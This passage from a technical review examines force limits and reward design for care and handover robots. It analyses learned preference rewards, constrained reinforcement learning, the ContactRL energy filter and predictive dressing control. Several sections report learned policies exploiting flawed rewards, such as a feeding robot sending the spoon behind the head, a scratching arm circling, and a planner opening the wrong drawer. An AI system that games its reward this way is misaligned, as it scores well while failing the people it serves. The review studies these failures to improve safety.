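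Hinckeldey and colleagues say these preference terms make up 40 to 50 per cent of the maximum reward per time step. Based on the maximum totals they list for whole trials, the share is 50 per cent for scratching and bathing, but only 29 per cent for the other three tasks. In those three, the preference terms equal 40 per cent of the task reward alone. Even 29 per cent is large compared with the weights on force in Assistive Gym.

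Giving preferences a large share of the reward still doesn't cap the force, and the shape of the force term makes it a weak deterrent. The term has its full value inside the preferred range and falls off along a bell curve outside it. With the default range of 1.5 to 3.5 N, the reward is full at 3 N, about a third of that at 4 N, about 4 per cent at 5 N, and practically nothing at 7 N. The term is never negative, so 100 N scores no worse than 7 N. The bonus for a good scratching motion also fades to zero at high force. If force and speed have equal weight within the preference part of the reward, a robot that ignores the force preference loses at most a quarter of the maximum reward in scratching and a seventh in feeding.

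Robots also adapted poorly to people whose preferences they had not encountered in training. Hinckeldey and colleagues trained robots with five simulated partners and tested them with 625 others. Performance dropped, almost entirely because of the new preferences, even though the simulator gave the robots each person's preferences as inputs. The test was deliberately hard, because the five training partners were the ones who cared most about speed. The drop was considerably smaller when the training group was larger or more representative.

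A designer who doesn't know a person's weights can try to learn them from the person's choices. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) did this for the feeding, drinking and scratching tasks in Assistive Gym, in *Personalization in Human-Robot Interaction through Preference-based Action Representation Learning*. Scripted users answered 5,000 comparisons for each task and each of three user types. The neutral user gave every penalty a weight of 1. The cautious user weighted high force near the target at 2.5 and the impatient user at 0.5, so the same force was penalized five times as heavily for the cautious user. That difference is reasonable for gentle contact but doesn't justify letting a robot hit impatient people harder, and a reward of this form has no separate place for a limit that applies to everyone.

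Wang and colleagues started from policies that could already do the tasks. When they continued training on the learned preference reward alone, the neutral user's score in feeding rose from 11.2 to 45.6, but the success rate fell from 92 to 73 per cent. Across all nine combinations of task and user, success fell by 11 to 22 percentage points. Their method instead keeps the original policy unchanged and trains a second network to adjust its actions toward the person's preferences. Success fell by only 2 to 8 points with this method.

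The preference scores come from the learned reward that also guided training, not from the scripted user's actual weights. The rise from 11.2 to 45.6 is therefore only weak evidence that the robot better satisfied the scripted user's preferences.

They also ran a feeding study with eight volunteers and a real arm. Each person gave 200 answers, 10 after being fed by the robot and 190 after watching videos. Nobody can feel a force in a video, so 95 per cent of the answers carried no direct information about touch. People rated the robot trained on the preference reward alone as more personal than the original, but they were no more satisfied with it. One reason was that it sometimes stopped the spoon too far from the mouth.

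### High accuracy, low success

Tien and colleagues used the feeding and scratching tasks from Assistive Gym and the simpler reaching task described earlier. They treated each simulator's own reward as the true reward.

For each task, the researchers trained an expert policy on the true reward. They then recorded 324 movements in which random actions replaced the expert's with a probability of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent, so the recordings ranged from skilled to aimless. They compared every movement with every other, making 52,326 pairs, and used the true reward to label the better movement in each pair. They trained a neural network on these labels to learn a reward, using the Bradley-Terry model. Finally, they trained a new policy on the learned reward alone for a million time steps and scored it with the true reward.

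These conditions favored the network, because every label was correct and it received every quantity that the true reward depended on. The test pairs came from 60 other movements.

| Task | Test accuracy of the learned reward | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |
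| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |

The fault was in the learned reward rather than in the training, which found behaviour that scored higher on that reward than good feeding or good scratching did. In the feeding task, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 277 by that reward, while the policy that fed people successfully scored 124. By the true reward, they scored −27 and 129 respectively. The scratching task showed the same pattern.

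Success in feeding rose from 5.7 per cent with 780 comparisons to 43.7 per cent with 7,140 and 60.3 per cent with 52,326, but success in scratching never exceeded 1.3 per cent. In a rare exception, the learned reward was roughly right for a simulated running robot when trained on the two larger datasets. That robot's true reward depends almost entirely on its forward speed.

The high accuracy is less impressive given how the pairs were generated. If each level of randomness supplied the same number of movements, about 84 per cent of the training pairs compare a more random movement with a less random one. A reward can order most of those correctly by detecting general competence. Few pairs remain that could train the reward to distinguish a good feeding movement from a slightly wrong one.

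### Why the spoon went behind the head

Nearly all the recorded feeding movements approached the mouth from the front. Let d be the spoon's position relative to the mouth in centimetres, negative in front of the face and positive beyond the mouth toward the back of the head. A correct reward for closeness is −|d|, which peaks at the mouth, but the network learned something closer to d itself.

| Position of the spoon | Correct reward, −\|d\| | Signed reward, d |
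|---|---|---|
| 30 cm in front | −30 | −30 |
| 10 cm in front | −10 | −10 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 10 cm beyond | −10 | +10 |
| 30 cm beyond | −30 | +30 |

The two rewards are identical in front of the face, so they rank any two spoon positions there the same way. If 2 per cent of test pairs include a spoon beyond the mouth and the signed reward ranks all of those pairs wrongly, it is still 98 per cent accurate. But nothing in the signed reward would make a robot that maximizes it stop at the mouth. Holding the spoon 30 cm beyond the mouth for 100 time steps earns 3,000 points, while holding it at the mouth for that long earns none.

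The real network also received other inputs, including the amount of food in the mouth, which is probably why the robot still fed the person in 60 per cent of trials. Tien and colleagues confirmed the mechanism by measuring how the learned reward changed with each input. The reward kept rising at a nearly constant rate along the line from the face to the back of the head, whereas a correct one would have started to fall once the spoon passed the mouth.

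The scratching robot had the same problem with distance, and its learned reward also gave spurious credit for commands to the last two joints of the arm. The trained robot therefore kept the tool near the itch and turned the end of its arm in circles. The learned reward had correctly penalized a flailing arm in the test data, but this kind of flailing was different enough that the reward favoured it.

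Scratching is also harder to describe than feeding. Under the true reward, a scratch counts only if the tool touches the target, has moved far enough since the last contact and presses with no more than a maximum force. The network received the necessary positions and forces as inputs but did not learn this rule. When Tien and colleagues added a single input indicating whether the robot had just completed a proper scratch, performance improved sharply. The result suggests that a network may not learn a contact limit from preferences, even when the preferences reflect the limit and the network receives the force as an input.

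### Distractors, wrong labels and hidden food

Some inputs to the learned rewards had no influence on the true reward, and including them made the problem worse. In the recordings of the reaching task, joint speed happened to correlate slightly with reward, so the network learned to reward speed slightly. During training, the arm could spin far faster than in most of the recordings, which earned it a large learned reward. Removing the irrelevant inputs greatly improved reaching. It did little for feeding, because the network's error in that task involved a relevant input, the distance between spoon and mouth.

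Tien and colleagues also simulated people who answer imperfectly. Some users chose at random when the options were close, some gave less weight to the early part of a movement, some skipped pairs in which both movements were poor, and some gave the wrong answer a tenth of the time. Test accuracy stayed high, but the resulting policies became much worse. One learned reward with a validation accuracy of 99.5 per cent led to worse behaviour than another that had learned from less data and had an accuracy of 98.5 per cent.

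The users who wavered over close options mislabelled fewer than 3 per cent of pairs. To see how those errors affected the feeding reward, Tien and colleagues measured the distance between each learned reward and the true reward, where zero means that both favour the same behaviour. An engineer who checked only the recorded movements would have chosen the worse reward. On those movements, the reward learned from imperfect answers was closer to the true reward than the one learned from perfect answers (0.136 against 0.165), but it was further away on the movements that the robot made during training (0.164 against 0.130).

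The learned reward performed worst when information was missing. When the network could not observe the food, the resulting robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food, and it succeeded in 4 per cent of trials. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded in 99 per cent, although it could not observe the food either. A robot can therefore act well without information that its reward depends on. In care, much of what makes a touch pleasant or unpleasant is similarly hidden, such as a bruise under a sleeve.

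### What a force limit would have stopped

Tien and colleagues worked entirely in simulation and did not test a force limit, so we can only infer what one would have changed.

A safety filter would have helped most where the wrong goal led to a collision. A spoon on its way behind the head can hit the face, and an arm that turns in circles close to the skin can strike it. Policies trained only to reach a target sometimes hit too hard, as happened in the handover experiments in the next section. In the spring model behind the ISO limits, an arm with an effective mass of 2 kg that hits a supported head at 0.5 m/s produces a peak force of about 190 N, almost three times the limit for the face. To stay within that limit, the filter would have to hold the arm to about 0.17 m/s near the head, though the learned reward could still have sent the spoon the wrong way at that speed.

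The same filter would have allowed much of the bad behaviour that Tien and colleagues saw. A spoon that hovers behind the head exerts no force on the person, and neither does an arm that circles a few centimetres above the skin. Both behaviours are useless and may well frighten someone who cannot move away. A robot could also poke the same spot a hundred times at 5 N without exceeding any force limit in the industrial standard.

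A force limit also doesn't change the learned reward. If the reward wrongly rises with force, the robot will press at the limit throughout the task, as the wiping robot did at 35 N. Engineers can add further limits, such as a maximum speed near the face or a region behind the head that the tool may not enter. These are worth having, but each covers a failure someone anticipated, and few people would have predicted the circling arm.

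### The same failure in newer systems

*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) finds that the problem also occurs when robots use a learned reward for planning rather than training. The planner it studies starts from a policy copied from demonstrations. At every step, the planner tries 256 variations of that policy's plan in simulation, scores each with a learned reward and carries out a weighted average of them. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the average favours the top-scoring plans.

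In one task, a simulated arm had to open a drawer. One author compared 300 pairs of movements, and the learned reward predicted held-out answers with 97 per cent accuracy. The copied policy opened the drawer in all 10 runs. When the planner strongly favoured the top-scoring plans, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs, with the arm pulling at the air about 10 cm in front of the handle.

The failure seems to come from the 55 pairs that the person could not tell apart. When Bakshi and Bose put every pair in its true order, including those 55, the planner opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, compared with none when they used only the decided pairs. The planner has to choose between slightly different plans, and the person could not say which of two similar movements was better. Comfort is likely to raise the same difficulty, since many people would struggle to rank two gentle wipes.

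Bakshi and Bose also prove how much damage such errors can do. Let σ be the standard deviation of the learned reward's error across the N candidate plans. If the planner spreads its choice evenly over the k best-scoring plans, the true gain over an average plan can fall short of the predicted gain by up to

σ × √(N/k − 1).

With 256 candidates, choosing among the best 128 risks a shortfall of at most σ, while choosing the single best risks a shortfall of about 16σ. Accuracy on held-out pairs does not measure σ, because the planner compares different plans. One drawer reward predicted 88 per cent of held-out answers, but its scores for the planner's candidates correlated at only 0.07 with their true values.

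The planning experiments were simulated, but *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a related failure on a real arm. The researchers trained policies in simulation to open the middle drawer, using a reward model that judged camera images. After this training, the real robot succeeded in 17.5 per cent of trials, up from 10.8 per cent, but it also opened the wrong drawer in 24.2 per cent, up from 8.3 per cent. Policies rewarded for actually completing the task succeeded about as often and opened the wrong drawer in 10 per cent of trials.

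Luo and colleagues explain this by looking at which outcomes training replaced. Most of the untrained robot's failures achieved nothing and scored very low. Opening the wrong drawer looked like progress and scored much higher, so after training the robot often opened a drawer where it would once have achieved nothing, sometimes the right one and sometimes the wrong one. By the same logic, if a bathing robot's early failures mostly miss the arm, a rough wipe that cleans the arm may score higher than those failures and become more common. The success rate would also rise, so anyone testing such a robot needs to count hard contacts separately.

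### Remedies

Tien and colleagues tried two obvious remedies without success. First, they trained a second network to tell the robot's behaviour apart from the recordings, and subtracted a penalty from the reward when the behaviour looked different. The results got worse because the robot had two imperfect networks to exploit. They also spent 50 rounds collecting new comparisons from the latest policy and retraining the reward, but the policies remained poor even though test error stayed very low.

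Newer proposals aim to learn more from each comparison. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) ask people to give a short reason for each choice. Suppose someone always prefers a robot to pick up a large red box over a small blue one. The choices alone don't show whether size or colour matters to them, but the reason "because it picks up the large box" shows that size does. The method turns the reason into a direction in the network's internal representation of a movement, then trains the reward so that differences along that direction explain the choice. In simulation, this raised reward accuracy by a factor of up to 1.5 when the colours changed, and policy performance on new tasks by a factor of up to 2.

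Reasons should help against irrelevant inputs such as joint speed, but they probably would not have prevented the feeding robot's failure. "Because the spoon is closer to the mouth" identifies the right quantity, but if the spoon is always in front of the face, both signed and absolute distance fit that reason.

*FLoRA* (2025) personalizes more conservatively, by keeping the original reward model and adjusting only a small number of added parameters to a new person's preferences. A few answers are then less likely to distort how the model scores the task, but the original model's mistakes are also kept.

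Bakshi and Bose got the largest improvement by collecting labels on the planner's own movements. With a drawer reward trained on computer-generated labels for 500 pairs of recorded movements, the planner succeeded in 11 of 20 runs. When half of the 500 pairs came from the planner's own movements, it succeeded in 8 of 10. When it also penalised plans on which five separately trained rewards disagreed, it succeeded in all 10. It is not clear why fresh labels helped here but not in the experiments of Tien and colleagues. One plausible reason is that the planner only tries variations on a copied policy, so its mistakes stay close to behaviour that the labels can cover, whereas reinforcement learning can move far away from that behaviour.

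Their safest remedy was to measure the learned reward's errors before relying on it. They ranked 100 pairs of the planner's candidate plans by true value, checked how many pairs the learned reward ordered correctly, and let the planner favour high scores only as strongly as that accuracy justified. The drawer then opened in every run. On the two tasks with the largest earlier losses, the robot earned only 86 to 94 per cent of what the copied policy earned by itself, so the learned reward brought no benefit there. With the reward learned from a person's answers, the check gave no basis for favouring any plan over another.

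A deployed robot has no access to true values, so a person would have to rank those pairs. When the author who had supplied the original labels ranked them, the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs, because the check can't expose a misjudgement that the same person repeats. When the other author ranked them, the planner relied on the learned reward far less and opened the drawer every time.

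## ContactRL: handovers under a penalty, a constraint and a speed cap

Writing a reward by hand avoids the risk of misreading people's choices, but engineers still have to decide where a force limit enters the system. *ContactRL* (Mulkana, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studied a penalty, a constraint and a run-time filter on one task, where a robot arm takes a small object, such as a screw or a gem, from a person's open palm. The gripper has to close around an object lying on the skin, so a rule against all contact would make the task impossible.

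ContactRL sets a limit of 50 N on the force pressing straight into the palm. The paper describes this as the force above which contact becomes uncomfortable, and it is about a third of ISO's limit for slow contact with the hand. In simulation, a robot trained with a penalty on force exceeded the limit in 0.2 per cent of runs. For trials with people, the paper adds a filter that caps the arm's speed and claims that this guarantees the force stays within the limit, but the ISO spring model does not support that claim.

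### The reward, term by term

The robot is a UR3e, a small industrial arm, with a two-finger gripper. In the simulator, the hand is a flat plate with a mass of 0.5 kg, and the object on it weighs 2 grams. At each step the policy receives nine numbers (the positions of the gripper and the hand, and the gripper's velocity) and chooses a small displacement of the gripper. The inputs don't include force, so the policy can't use it to adjust its contact with the palm and has to learn an approach that ends gently. A run ends when the robot grasps the object, or after 150 steps.

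The reward is a weighted sum of four terms:

R = w_r · reach + w_s · force + w_j · jerk + w_p · proximity.

The reach term subtracts the distance between gripper and hand at every step and adds 500 points when the gripper reaches the object. The jerk term is meant to discourage abrupt changes from one step to the next, although the published formula adds the size of the change where it should presumably subtract it. The proximity term rewards long steps, but less so as the gripper nears the hand.

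The force term is zero until contact. After that, Mulkana and colleagues define it in two cases, with F for the force on the palm and F_τ for the 50 N limit:

- up to the limit, F_τ · (1 − F/F_τ)
- above the limit, −F_τ · (F − F_τ)/F_τ

Both expressions simplify to 50 − F. The reward therefore falls by one point per newton (before weighting) both below and above the 50 N limit, with no extra penalty for crossing it.

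Mulkana and colleagues designed this term by hand rather than fitting it to anyone's preferences, and it is the same for every user. Its influence depends on its size relative to the 500-point bonus. Without the small terms, a contact scores 500 + w_s · (50 − F).

| Force on the palm | Score with a force weight of 1 | Score with a force weight of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 N | 540 | 580 |
| 50 N | 500 | 500 |
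| 100 N | 450 | 400 |
| 300 N | 250 | 0 |

Even with the larger weight, the robot scores 100 points for hitting the palm with 250 N, whereas it gets only small deductions for distance if it never reaches the object. It learns to touch gently because gentle contacts score higher. If it couldn't find a gentle way to get the object, this reward would favour a hard contact over not reaching the object at all.

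### What each term changed

To choose the weights, the researchers trained policies on five versions of the reward and tested each in 1,000 simulated runs. With the reach term alone, the force passed 50 N in 52 per cent of runs. Adding the force term with a weight of 1 cut that to 13 per cent without making the handover slower. With the final version, which had a force weight of 2 and weights of 1 on the other three terms, the force passed 50 N in 0.2 per cent of runs, and the median peak force was below 10 N.

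Doubling the force weight alone had made the robot overcautious. The discount factor of 0.99 per step helps to explain why. Postponing a contact by one step reduces its value by about 1 per cent, or 5 to 6 points. One more step of slow approach is therefore worth taking if it lowers the force by more than about 5 N with a weight of 1, but only 3 N with a weight of 2, so the robot keeps slowing down for longer. Early training probably adds to the effect. An untrained arm hits hard, and with a weight of 2 any contact above 300 N loses points overall, compared with 550 N for a weight of 1. A robot whose first contacts mostly lose points may learn to avoid the hand before discovering that it can touch it softly.

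Mulkana and colleagues solved this by adding a jerk term and a proximity term while keeping the force weight at 2. With only the jerk term added, speeds became more uniform, but the gripper could still arrive too abruptly. With both terms, the robot made the fastest safe handovers of all five versions. The researchers did not test both terms with a force weight of 1, so the experiment can't show whether the doubled weight was necessary.

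It is also odd that these two terms made so much difference. If the simulator measures distance in metres, a 2 cm step taken 30 cm from the hand earns 0.015 proximity points when the hand is 40 cm from the origin, while reaching the object earns 500. Unless the program scales the terms up, some of the improvement may come from chance differences between training runs.

### How a multiplier learns

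Constrained training is meant to replace choosing weights by trial and error. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) compares it to adjusting a self-driving car's fine for collisions until the car meets a set collision rate.

The adjustable fine is the Lagrange multiplier λ. The Lagrangian method trains the policy π to maximize

J(π) − λ · (J_C(π) − d),

where J is the expected reward, J_C the expected cost and d the limit on that cost. After each round of training it updates the multiplier:

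λ_new = max(0, λ + η · (J_C(π) − d)).

The step size η determines how much the multiplier λ changes at each update. A negative λ would reward the robot for causing harm, so the update takes the maximum with zero.

The wiping robot from the first section shows how this can go wrong. Its reward for pressing with F newtons was 2F − 0.02F², and its limit was 35 N. With a multiplier λ on force, the force that scores highest is 50 − 25λ newtons. If λ starts at zero and the policy finds that force in every round, the force changes as follows.

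| Step size η | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50 N | 42.5 N | 38.8 N | 36.9 N | 35.9 N |
| 0.06 | 50 N | 27.5 N | 38.8 N | 33.1 N | 35.9 N |
| 0.08 | 50 N | 20 N | 50 N | 20 N | 50 N |

With the smallest step size, the force approaches the limit from above, so the robot exceeds the limit in every round until then. With the largest, the force never settles, and it averages exactly 35 N over any even number of rounds even though the robot presses with 50 N in half of them.

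Real policies take many rounds to respond to a new multiplier, which makes the swings worse. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, note that the update acts as an integral controller, reacting only to accumulated error. They add terms for the current excess and for how fast the cost is rising, so the multiplier can respond before a large error builds up. This damped the oscillations in their tests. *Lagrangian Methods*, the guide to the widely used OmniSafe software library, still warns that results depend on the starting value and step size. If either is too large, the robot may earn little reward; otherwise, it may break the constraint.

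Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), by Achiam and colleagues, computes a new multiplier each round instead of carrying one over from the last. It runs the current policy and uses the recorded data to estimate how small changes to the policy would affect reward and cost. It then looks for the change that raises reward most while keeping the new policy close to the old one and its predicted cost within the limit. Solving this problem produces the multiplier. If no policy close enough to the old one would meet the limit, CPO takes the step that lowers cost fastest for that round, regardless of its effect on reward.

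The predictions are approximations, and *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) notes that the resulting errors force CPO to take extra recovery steps, which may not work well in practice.

Achiam and colleagues also showed that results can be very sensitive to the size of a fixed penalty. They rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and penalized it for leaving a safe zone. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot violated the safe-zone limit heavily, and with 5 it never learned to earn any reward. CPO found a workable trade-off without a hand-picked coefficient.

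### The comparison in simulation

In 1,000 simulated runs with the hand in random positions, Mulkana and colleagues compared their robot with one trained by CPO and another trained by SAC-Lagrangian. ContactRL itself uses Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which rewards some randomness in the robot's actions so that the robot keeps exploring. SAC-Lagrangian adds a learned multiplier to SAC.

| | ContactRL | CPO | SAC-Lagrangian |
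|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 87.17% | 33.33% | 55.60% |
| Time | 0.50 s | 0.35 s | 1.08 s |
| Mean force ± standard deviation | 9.90 ± 14.70 N | 6.09 ± 44.02 N | 14.77 ± 29.55 N |
| Violations of the 50 N limit | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Violation rate | 0.20% | 2.41% | 0.20% |
| Jerk (root mean square) | 931 m/s³ | 1,355 m/s³ | 3,924 m/s³ |

ContactRL clearly did the task best, but it was no safer than SAC-Lagrangian. Each had one violation, which is too few to estimate a rate reliably. The counts and percentages are also inconsistent, because one violation is 0.20 per cent of 500 runs, while seven are 2.41 per cent of about 290. The percentages may cover only some of the runs.

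CPO had the lowest mean force and the most violations. Its standard deviation was 44 N, seven times the mean, which suggests many light touches and a few very hard ones. The mean may also understate how hard CPO's contacts were. If the robot never reached the hand in any failed run, and the mean includes those runs, CPO's mean force per contact was about 18 N, compared with 11 N for ContactRL.

### Constraints or tuning?

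The table is doubtful evidence that a well-chosen penalty beats a constraint, because ContactRL is very close to SAC-Lagrangian with the multiplier frozen at 2. If the cost is the contact force, the limit is 50 N and the multiplier is 2, the Lagrangian term −λ · (F − d) becomes 2 · (50 − F), which is exactly ContactRL's weighted force term. If SAC-Lagrangian had the same cost and other reward terms, and its multiplier had settled at 2, both methods would have been training for the same objective. The gap in success must therefore come from the limit, the multiplier's path during training, the other reward terms or the amount of training.

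Mulkana and colleagues do not report what quantity the two baselines had to limit, what the limit was or how long they trained. A 50 N cap on the average force seems unlikely, because the multiplier would then have fallen until the average rose to about 50 N, with many contacts above it, whereas SAC-Lagrangian averaged 15 N. Either its constraint was much stricter or its multiplier had risen too high and not come back down. Both would make a robot slow and likely to avoid touching the hand, which fits SAC-Lagrangian's handover time of more than a second.

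Other research shows how much a strict limit can reduce reward. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) reports 2,480 training runs on eight simulated tasks. In one, where a robot drives to a goal past hazards, tightening the cost limit from 25 to 10 cut the reward under the standard multiplier update from 22.8 to 6.6. In another, where the robot drives in a circle, the same change made almost no difference. No update rule was best across all tasks and limits. The version with the extra control terms kept a reward of 22.3 in the goal task under the strict limit, but only by incurring a cost of 27.5, almost three times the limit.

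*Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) goes further and sets the cost limit to zero, as a designer who wants no contact above 50 N would naturally do. With that limit, the Lagrangian methods became unstable in training and could not reach a reasonable reward. Robot arms may themselves add difficulty, since *Saute RL* (2022) reports that none of the Lagrangian methods it tested converged on a simple simulated reaching task.

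CPO's result looks even more like a training problem. Ray, Achiam and Amodei tested CPO on 18 simulated tasks in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It broke its limits on nearly all of them but earned 78 per cent as much reward as a standard unconstrained algorithm. Two Lagrangian methods mostly stayed within their limits but earned only 24 and 33 per cent as much. This contradicted the earlier finding of Achiam and colleagues that CPO enforces constraints better. In both studies, a robot that broke the limit earned reward by doing so. In the handover task, however, CPO broke the limit most often and also succeeded least, so it probably had not learned the task properly. CPO needs fresh data for every update, while SAC reuses old data, so an equal number of training steps would put CPO at a disadvantage.

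Ray and colleagues warn against treating their hand-tuned results as the best each method can do. The same caution applies here because ContactRL had five versions of its reward, and the paper describes no comparable search for the baselines. The comparison is good evidence that constrained training needs careful tuning, which is a drawback in practice, but weak evidence that a constraint is the wrong way to express a force limit. A fairer test would give all three methods the same reward terms, try several limits and multiplier settings, and compare success at equal violation rates.

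A better-founded objection to both baselines is that they constrain an average. In a simulated driving task in *Saute RL*, CPO's mean cost was 16.75, but 1 per cent of runs had a cost of 73 or more. The paper's method adds the remaining safety budget to what the robot observes and is designed to keep almost every run within that budget. Its cost was zero in at least 99 per cent of runs, and its reward was only slightly lower (2.81 against 2.91). Constrained training can therefore control rare bad runs, at least in simulation, if the constraint applies to individual runs.

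### The energy filter and the handover trial

Before letting the robot touch people, Mulkana and colleagues added a filter between the policy and the motors. They had found that random variation in the policy's actions could still produce sudden late movements. The filter first smooths the command to remove rapid jitter. It then applies a control barrier function based on kinetic energy,

h = 0.30 J − ½mv²,

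where v is the speed of the gripper and m is 0.93 kg, the moving mass that they assume for arm and gripper. They chose the budget of 0.30 J empirically.

For a command that sets velocity directly, this amounts to a speed limit of √(2 × 0.30 / 0.93), or about 0.80 m/s. If the policy commands 1.2 m/s, the filter scales the command down to 0.80 m/s and keeps its direction. Slower commands pass unchanged apart from the smoothing. The calculation uses neither the hand's position nor the measured force, so the limit is the same half a metre from the hand as one centimetre away.

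Twelve healthy people then took part in 360 handovers. Each held five objects in two positions, three times each, while a sensor in the robot's wrist recorded the force. The peak force was below 10 N in every handover, below 7 N in 95 per cent of them and most often around 1 N. Typical forces were highest for a cylinder and a screw and lowest for a cube. Forces also differed noticeably between participants, which Mulkana and colleagues attribute to hand position and personal comfort. The degrees of freedom in the statistical tests of object and position match an analysis of eight people, so the tests may leave out four participants.

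The result is encouraging for this robot and this task, but the participants helped. They were told to be cautious, and some moved their hands to complete the pickup. The robot needed the help, because in separate reaching tests it missed its target by 4 cm in height on average and came within 1 cm overall only half the time. Mulkana and colleagues state that the hand movements did not affect the force measurements, but they did not test this with people who kept still. They also did not collect comfort ratings.

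A low force can also be uncomfortable. If a screw presses into the palm with 10 N over 0.1 cm², the pressure is 100 N/cm², which would hurt at many of the places Han and colleagues tested. Neither the reward nor the filter contains a pressure limit, and Mulkana and colleagues leave contact area to future work.

The trial also provides little evidence about the filter's effect. In the spring model behind the ISO limits, a 0.93 kg robot that produces 10 N on a free hand is moving at about 0.06 m/s, less than a tenth of the speed the filter allows. Something else kept the contacts gentle, probably the robot's learned slow approach and the participants' care. Every handover with a person used the filter, so the trial can't show whether it prevented any hard contacts.

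### Checking the 0.30 J budget

Mulkana and colleagues argue that a bound on energy must also bound contact force, because force depends on how quickly momentum changes. That is true only if something sets a minimum stopping time. At 0.80 m/s, the assumed 0.93 kg mass has a momentum of 0.75 newton-seconds. Stopping it with a steady force of 50 N takes 15 milliseconds. A stiffer contact stops it sooner and with more force, but the filter's calculation doesn't include stiffness.

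The spring model supplies one. The derivation by Zanella and colleagues can be solved for force instead of speed. With E for the robot's kinetic energy, k for the stiffness of the tissue, and m_R and m_H for the effective masses of robot and hand, the peak force is

F = √(2kE · m_H / (m_R + m_H)) for a free hand, and

F = √(2kE) for a trapped one.

With ISO's values for the hand (k = 75,000 N/m and m_H = 0.6 kg) and the full budget of 0.30 J, the results are

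F = √(2 × 75,000 × 0.30 × 0.6/1.53) ≈ 133 N for a free hand, and

F = √(2 × 75,000 × 0.30) ≈ 212 N for a trapped one.

The filter would therefore permit a force of more than twice the 50 N limit on a free hand and more than four times the limit on a trapped one. To keep the force on a trapped hand below 50 N, the energy budget would have to be 50² / (2 × 75,000), or about 0.017 J, 18 times smaller. For a free hand it could be about 0.043 J. The speed cap would fall from 0.80 m/s to 0.19 m/s for a trapped hand and 0.30 m/s for a free one.

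These forces would not necessarily cause injury. The 133 N force is below both ISO limits for the hand, which are 140 N for lasting contact and 280 N for short contact. The 212 N force is below only the short-contact limit. The speed cap gives some protection, but it does not guarantee that forces stay within the limit the designers chose.

Even if the assumed stiffness is wrong, the guarantee probably still fails. Force grows with the square root of stiffness, so if the palm were four times softer than ISO assumes, the forces would still be 66 N and 106 N. To keep the force on a trapped hand to 50 N at the present speed, the hand and gripper together would have to deform by 12 mm. Soft fingertips could provide that, but the calculation would then have to include them.

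The assumed mass matters more, because 0.93 kg is low for an arm with a gripper. For the larger Franka Panda, ISO's shortcut gave an estimate of 5.5 kg, and detailed calculation typically gave less than 2 kg. The filter calculates its speed limit from the assumed mass, so a heavier arm moving at that limit would exceed the energy budget.

| Effective mass of the robot | Energy at 0.80 m/s | Peak force, free hand | Peak force, trapped hand | Speed that keeps a trapped hand below 50 N |
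|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 kg (ContactRL's value) | 0.30 J | 133 N | 212 N | 0.19 m/s |
| 2 kg | 0.65 J | 149 N | 311 N | 0.13 m/s |
| 5.5 kg | 1.8 J | 162 N | 516 N | 0.08 m/s |

As with the ISO speed limits, the robot's mass matters mainly when the hand is trapped. An open palm in mid-air is free to move, but people who pass screws across a workbench often rest their hands on the bench, where a hand can be trapped.

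A lower cap need not apply to the whole movement. If the robot slowed to 0.19 m/s only for the last 5 cm, the handover would take about 0.2 seconds longer than at full permitted speed. The filter would then need the hand's position, which the policy already receives.

### A slow push

No speed cap limits the force of a slow push. When the gripper stands still, its kinetic energy is zero, so h is at its maximum and the filter treats the state as perfectly safe, even if the motors are pressing the gripper into someone's hand.

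This is a practical concern because the arm in these experiments follows position commands. Zhang and colleagues note that commanding a position inside a stiff surface produces large forces, and they treat sustained force as a separate hazard from impact. With ISO's stiffness value, a gripper that comes to rest 0.7 mm below the surface of a trapped hand presses with about 50 N. The robot's average height error in the reaching tests was 60 times that distance. The participants' hands were free and gave way when pressed, but a hand lying on a table can't.

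If the gripper moves into a trapped hand at 1 cm per second, its kinetic energy is about one six-thousandth of the budget, but the force rises by 750 N per second and passes 50 N after 0.07 seconds. The force keeps rising until the motors reach their limit or another safety function stops the arm.

The wrist sensor could detect such a push in time, since it takes a reading every 4 milliseconds, or about 16 before the force reaches 50 N. It could not do this for an impact, because in the spring model the force on a free hand peaks about 3.5 milliseconds after first contact, and the peak could pass before the controller has a reading to act on. The robot would therefore need a low enough speed before it touches the hand, and a limit on measured force from then on.

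## Robot-assisted dressing with a limit on predicted force

A robot that pulls a sleeve up someone's arm may never touch the person directly, but the cloth presses on the arm. A force sensor in the robot's wrist measures the total pull on the gripper, but not where the garment presses or how hard. If a tight cuff presses on a person's wrist with 20 N on each side, the two forces cancel, and the sensor registers only the friction as the cuff slides along the arm. The cloth also hides much of the arm from the robot's camera.

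A robot that reacts only to measured force may also pull too hard before it can respond, because a sleeve that snags on an elbow can go from slack to taut within a short movement. Researchers have therefore built dressing robots that predict the force of a movement before making it. If the prediction is too low, the robot can still exceed the force limit.

### The hospital gown controller of 2017

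In *Deep Haptic Model Predictive Control for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2017), Erickson, Clever and colleagues trained two neural networks on 10,800 simulated attempts to pull a hospital gown onto an arm. The simulator could calculate where the cloth pressed and how hard, which is very difficult to measure on a real person. One network predicted what the robot's wrist sensor would read after a candidate movement. The other converted sensor readings into estimated forces at 37 points on the fist, forearm and upper arm.

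Five times a second, the robot compared 28 movements and made the one with the lowest cost:

cost = 0.5 × (total predicted force)² − 20 × (forward motion) + 0.5 × (rotation).

This is a penalty on force, so enough forward motion could outweigh it. The only hard limit was a separate monitor that stopped the robot when the measured force passed 10 N.

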